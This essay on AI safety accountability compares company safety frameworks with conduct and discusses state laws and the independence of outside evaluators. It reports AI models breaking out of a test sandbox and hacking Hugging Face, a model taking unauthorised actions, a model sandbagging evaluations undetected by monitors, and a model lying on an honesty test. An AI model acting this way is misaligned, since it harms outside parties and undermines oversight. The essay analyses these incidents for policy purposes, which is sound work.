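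Ristea and Mavroudis propose using two sets of prompts. Anyone could run the public set and check the results, while testers would keep the other set private and replace it regularly. If the public prompts showed no change but the private ones did, that would suggest the company had tuned its model to the public test.

The private prompts work only if they look like ordinary traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend spreading them over different accounts, locations and patterns of use. A company's security team could mistake that for a fraud ring and close the accounts. A regulator with legal authority to test in secret would be in a much safer position than a university doing the same under the ordinary terms of service.

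## Safety commitments compared with company conduct

A regulator who could test AI products in secret would still need a standard to judge them by. For the worst risks, the most detailed standards are mostly those that AI companies wrote for themselves in their safety frameworks. These promises can fail to protect people even if the companies keep them.

### Four gaps between promises and results

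The simplest gap between a company's safety commitments and its conduct is a broken promise. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That is a poor excuse, because a programmer who leaves an AI agent to work alone depends on it to report honestly what it did.

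Other promises are too vague to test. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would work on "empowering trust and safety teams". A company could claim to have kept that promise by hiring one more safety engineer, and nobody could prove it wrong. Google made a more specific promise in its framework, to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations still applied, then added that it had done more. The increase looks material, but a puzzle score doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and Google hadn't defined which kind of performance counted.

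A company can also revise a promise before it applies. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI replaced this rule in April 2025, when by its own account none of its models could yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of a model with "High" capability once the company decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

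This change was smaller than it looks, because the old rating also took safeguards into account, so a very capable model with good filters could have been rated medium. Fortune (2025) reported a more controversial addition, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing them, conclude that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

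Finally, a company can keep a safety promise while its product still causes the harm the promise was meant to prevent. OpenAI's framework commits it to measuring how well its models can hack, using versions that rarely refuse, because a determined attacker would find ways round the refusals. OpenAI was running this promised testing in July 2026 when its models reached Hugging Face's systems and harmed that company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

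Fines can discourage a company from breaking a promise, but they don't help if the promise was vague or inadequate, in which case someone has to write a better one.

### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the eight White House commitments, most of them in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four indicators, including whether the company took steps to protect children.

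The researchers then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

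Wang and colleagues based Apple's 13% score only on what the company had published, and used no news reports, leaks or outside tests. A zero therefore means that they found too little published evidence, not that Apple broke the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. Apple also signed in July 2024, a year after OpenAI, and so had only about five months before the cut-off. A company that protects its model weights very well also has good reason not to describe that protection in public.

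A high score can also be misleading because a company could earn the point for protecting children by documenting some steps, whether or not they worked. OpenAI ranked first in this study, and states are now suing it over its claims about children's safety.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. They may take safety more seriously than the others, or they may just have more people to write reports. We also can't tell from the study whether the commitments changed anything, since a company that already tested its models could sign and carry on as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did to meet it.

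The scores are best read as measuring how much an outsider could confirm. By that standard, 53% is poor, because a company could often have raised its score just by describing what it already did.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

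| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Plans for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns on AI, and its views affect the index. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, but this indicator alone can't explain an F. The panel included the founder of Encode, an advocacy group that has criticised OpenAI, but also academics such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

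The five companies that answered the institute's survey also got the five highest overall grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the panel more information it could credit, and taking part was itself one of the indicators in the assessment.

In its most important finding, the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. This finding depends less on politics because anyone can check it by comparing the old documents with the new ones.

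### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

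Anthropic's main argument, which Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes, is about competition:

1. If one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
2. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.
3. So a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation and said the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for.

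Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model was too dangerous for its safeguards, it would have had to stop while its rivals continued. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

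The argument about competition is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals. It bet that other companies and governments would follow, and they mostly didn't. Outsiders have learned that the promise would last only while it was fairly easy to keep, which makes the next such promise from anyone less valuable.

Karnofsky gives a better reason, which is that a person may start to see test results differently if failing her own company's product would cost billions. But this supports having someone else judge the results at least as strongly as it supports removing the penalty for failing.

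Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and no public evidence shows that it had reached a point where the old version required a pause. This looks more like revising a promise before it applied than breaking one. The difference may not matter much to people who joined Anthropic because of that promise.

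Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

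The delay may have a small effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can still make progress during the six weeks without one large training run.

Still, the two pauses are good evidence that Anthropic would sometimes slow down even after dropping the promise. They do less to make the company accountable. Under the old policy, an outsider could argue that Anthropic had reached a point where it had said it would stop. If it starts the delayed run in January with its security work half finished, critics will find it much harder to name a rule it broke.

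### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework, which covers models with High cyber capability. Under the column on safeguards, OpenAI must have protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by its own staff. Misalignment is when a model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions, rather than because a user asked it to. According to the column on risk, such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

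OpenAI reads that phrase as a condition, so only a model with both abilities needs the extra protections. It told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intent in the report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that it was confident it had complied with California law. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and uses substitutes.

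The critics' reading is more natural. The column on safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI can point to another table, where the entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards. However, that entry requires the report whenever a model has High capability in any tracked category.

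Even on OpenAI's reading, the company relied on tests it knew were imperfect when it decided to release the model. OpenAI has said it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out, and it could have made the same cautious assumption about autonomy.

OpenAI also resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the same document that announced the model's safeguards. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. The same reasoning applies to a safety framework, even though it isn't a contract, because OpenAI could have clarified the wording before it needed to rely on it.

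The California Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan reported no ruling. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's move away from non-profit control, still wrote that "some have claimed" the violation occurred.

### What a "Critical" rating required

"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

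On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of the model's reasoning. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra. On 18 August, the company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller-scale work continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, and on 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

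| What the framework provided | What OpenAI did | Did the two match? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during development | Added isolation, network limits and monitoring | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical-level controls | Paused some work and continued the rest | Only if the controls announced in August count |
| An expected update to the framework before any model became Critical | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, then rated Astra Critical without publishing the revision | No |
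| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Judged its safeguards sufficient | Yes, by OpenAI's account |

The commitment to halt is the hardest to judge. OpenAI could argue that it specified the controls the same day it announced the possible rating, so any required halt ended almost immediately. The framework doesn't define how detailed the controls must be or where OpenAI must publish them. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising when it should have been following standards it had already written. That criticism is fair, because a rule that a company can satisfy by writing a list on the day barely constrains it. But OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the framework, so it missed its own expectation rather than breaking a firm promise.

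OpenAI gave up computing power and research time for safety. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and the delays affected its most valuable research. Its tests suggest that the safety work helped. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

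OpenAI ran these tests itself, and another of its findings makes them harder to rely on. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when testers told it to, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. Still, monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on in deciding to release the model.

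If its own account is right, OpenAI has since become more willing to hold models back. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company has held back to meet its safety standards, and describes new safety reviews at each stage of development.

### How state laws make a framework binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also forbids misleading statements about their compliance. The state doesn't specify in detail what a framework must promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarised the duty as adopting a plan of your choice, being honest about it, and changing it when you need to.

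New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation.

If a city let each restaurant write its own hygiene code and fined those that broke it, a restaurant that promised to clean its counters every hour could be fined for missing one cleaning, while one that promised "appropriate cleaning" could hardly be fined at all. The law would make promises partly enforceable, but it would also give restaurants a reason to promise less.

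Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for SB 53 and the European code. It describes its top level of cyber risk in almost the same words as the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that it leaves out the duty to stop development. OpenAI instead commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

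OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires and uses different definitions. OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. There is a good argument for keeping the framework separate from legal requirements. If every sentence of a policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would soon remove the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about the company's aims. But under this separation, if OpenAI ignored its promise to halt development, California might have no legal commitment to enforce.

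Dean Ball has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either. AI has no system comparable to the one for American financial reporting, in which a non-profit board of experts writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

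### Why California didn't require a report in July

Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow of that office said at a hearing on 10 August that the July 2026 incident "did not meet the threshold" for required reporting, according to Mission Local.

The incident apparently fell outside California's AI law for two reasons. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty mainly concerns incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody reported either at Hugging Face. Mission Local adds that the law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's models were being evaluated at the time.

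The reporting exception for evaluations makes sense up to a point. If AI companies had to report every alarming test result, they might run fewer tests, and a carmaker shouldn't have to file an accident report for every crash test. But if a test car leaves the track and breaks a neighbour's fence, it matters little to the neighbour that it was a test. A better exception would end when a test affects someone outside the company.

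A report under SB 53 would have gone only to the state, so the law wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone else found out. The public learned of the intrusion because Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its part in it five days later.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident, but he told KQED that he still considers SB 53 a strong law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, was less sure, and said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A company that doesn't have to report an incident to the state may still have broken another rule, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into this one.

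### Would the fines deter anyone?

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will break a rule if its gain, G, is larger than the penalty it expects, which is the chance of getting caught, p, multiplied by the fine, F:

G > p × F

SB 53 sets the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a $1 million fine would hardly have increased it.

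Suppose a company of this size could release a model a week early by skipping a safeguard, and that this raised its revenue for the week by 1%, or about $13 million. If the state had a one-in-ten chance of proving the violation, the expected fine would be $100,000. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would still gain about $12 million after paying the fine. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about $130 million to deter it. A court could impose a larger total fine by finding several violations, but it would have to find about 130 to reach that amount.

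The chance of getting caught is also partly up to the company. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of an AI company that sells to a business customer. In simplified form, the company's expected penalty is

F × q × (p + a),

where q is the chance that the product causes harm, p is the chance that the company's records and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and a is the extra exposure from independent audits. The company can spend money on precautions, which lower q. It can also be more open, which raises p.

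Being more open than customers or regulators require costs the company money and makes a penalty more likely, so in the model the company does only the required minimum. A customer that would find it expensive to switch also has less reason to monitor the product, because it can't do much with what it finds. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the paperwork is in order but the company does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

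They give an example in which the product has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company takes no precautions.

| Situation | Level of precautions | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0.60 | 0% |

The researchers chose these numbers for illustration. The zero comes from their assumption that each extra unit of precaution removes the same amount of risk until none is left, which no real safety engineer would expect. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Audits help because the company can't reduce them by keeping worse records. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In the model, incident reports provide another source of evidence, and liability for harm helps even when a regulator can't show which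 precaution the company skipped.

The arithmetic leaves out most of what a company has to lose. Families and states can sue, sometimes for far more than $1 million, and an investigation takes up executives' time even if it finds nothing. Customers may leave, and a scandal can lead to a stricter law. Employees matter too, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. An accident may also harm the company itself, as happened when OpenAI's models compromised parts of its research systems.

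These other consequences seem to matter more than the fines. OpenAI owed California neither a report nor a fine over the July incident, yet it delayed its largest training run by weeks and accepted the cost of more monitoring. A company that compared only the gain with the expected fine wouldn't have done that. Some of OpenAI's leaders and staff presumably also don't want to cause a disaster, a motive that is hard to quantify.

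But many of these consequences also depend on somebody finding out. Hugging Face noticed that something had broken into its systems and told the public. If a company skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong right away, there is no outside victim to report it, and the public will probably hear about it only from an employee, an auditor or a court.

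## What makes an outside evaluator independent

An auditor can reveal a skipped safety test only if the company lets her see the records and can't stop her from publishing what she finds. People often ask whether such an evaluator is independent as if the answer were yes or no. It is clearer to ask five separate questions:

1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who chooses what the evaluator examines?
3. Who grants access, and who can withdraw it?
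4. Who can edit the report?
5. Who decides whether to publish it?

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. A university researcher who tests ChatGPT on her own grant can publish whatever she likes, but she sees only what any customer sees, and OpenAI can close her account. A consultant working for OpenAI may get to read the training records but need permission to mention them.

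Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, studies whether AI developers might lose control of their most advanced models. It ran early trials of its methods on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did this work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR objected to people calling the work an audit.

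METR's funding is largely independent of the companies it studies. It comes mostly from donations, and METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give METR large amounts of free access to their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

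### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

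Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None announced |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

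Under this scheme, the evaluators with the most access are also freer to publish. But deep access comes with conditions that researchers with ordinary accounts don't face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder for anyone to compare OpenAI's safeguards with Anthropic's. Anthropic can also ask METR to leave out more of its findings as METR learns more secrets.

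Anthropic's position on publication seems to have changed quickly. In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

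According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw.

### The October review

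METR had criticised Anthropic's risk reports before it announced this arrangement. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on the risk of AI speeding up its own development didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the section depended substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

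On 20 October, METR published a review of another section, from Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

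METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but METR's reason for thinking so will get weaker as the models improve. An outside evaluator can agree that a risk is low for now and still find that the safeguards against it don't work. A news story that reported only the agreement would be accurate but would miss most of the point.

Access also changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

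### What Anthropic redacted in November

In its assessment of 5 November, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If it is, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than regulators or Anthropic expect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data.

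METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the main public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR analysed the data in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

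METR also guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Readers cannot see much of the evidence that would help them assess these judgments, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

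In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The safety reason is good if the redacted pages describe, say, a training method that any rival could copy. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide that method even if it were harmless, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous. McCandlish said this work was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, so the November redactions don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower right under the October arrangement.

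The assessment is still decent evidence that METR was free to publish unwelcome conclusions. People whom Anthropic didn't pay saw the evidence and reached a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress. They published it two weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

A reader can't check how METR got from the evidence to those conclusions. For example, METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress from getting faster. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the reader can't judge how hard METR looked. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.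 The redactions are also no reason to assume that the hidden evidence is more alarming than the conclusion.

Public data wouldn't have settled the question either. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. The acceleration is much clearer with the unreleased models included, and only Anthropic could provide their scores.

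METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just below two, and it wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

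The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because McCandlish had already promised an update on the policy.

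### Influence without a veto

A company can affect what goes into an evaluator's report without controlling the report. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

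OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

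METR takes no money from OpenAI, but an evaluator that wants another invitation has a reason to be tactful even when nobody threatens it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Tact may sometimes be the right choice, since a harsh report that ended all outside investigations would leave the public knowing less. Tact also hasn't kept METR from publishing criticism. On 22 October, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. But readers can't see which sentences an evaluator softened, although METR and Redwood at least told readers that they had softened some.

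### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Most evaluators can't count on $71 million from donors. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to be its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty might still do excellent work, but if Anthropic disliked the result, Accenture could lose its other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

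The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report false compliance, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

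The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. Rechecking a smoke measurement is also much easier than rechecking an AI evaluation. A second inspector can put another probe in the same chimney, but there is no standard instrument for measuring whether a model is misaligned.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the leading AI companies. Auditors would check the companies' claims against non-public information and look at the whole organisation, including models the company uses only internally. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the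 technology or organisation to do that. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have to worry about more than displeasing their clients.

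The proposal is weakest on payment, where it calls for urgently exploring alternatives but doesn't choose one. The paper's many contributors include people from METR and other organisations that carry out evaluations. Some of them could benefit from more demand for audits, though they also know more than most people about what goes wrong in an audit.

One of its recommendations would help with the November redactions. A company could publish a summary or redacted version but give the full report to its board and, in some cases, a regulator. Anthropic's rivals wouldn't get the roadmap that worried McCandlish, and someone other than METR could check the reasoning.

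Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do this. The main weakness of METR's position at Anthropic is that a developer can avoid an audit by not inviting anyone, and the Illinois law will end that option for the developers it covers.

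But Gujarat's factories had compulsory audits too, and many of the readings were false. Whether Illinois does better will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether an auditor who writes an unfavorable report gets hired again. A yearly audit could also go out of date quickly. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic now makes as much progress between annual audits as it used to make in about two years. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

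An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have to please a client, but its donors create a smaller pressure. Many people give to METR because they fear advanced AI, and they might give less if it kept finding nothing to fear. METR agreed in October that the current risk was low, which suggests that this pressure doesn't decide its conclusions. Another model is to fund oversight through fees from the industry, as some American bank regulators do. A bank that dislikes its examiner can't respond by paying less, but a lender could still switch regulators. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator in 2007, before the financial crisis.

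### Universities and platform data

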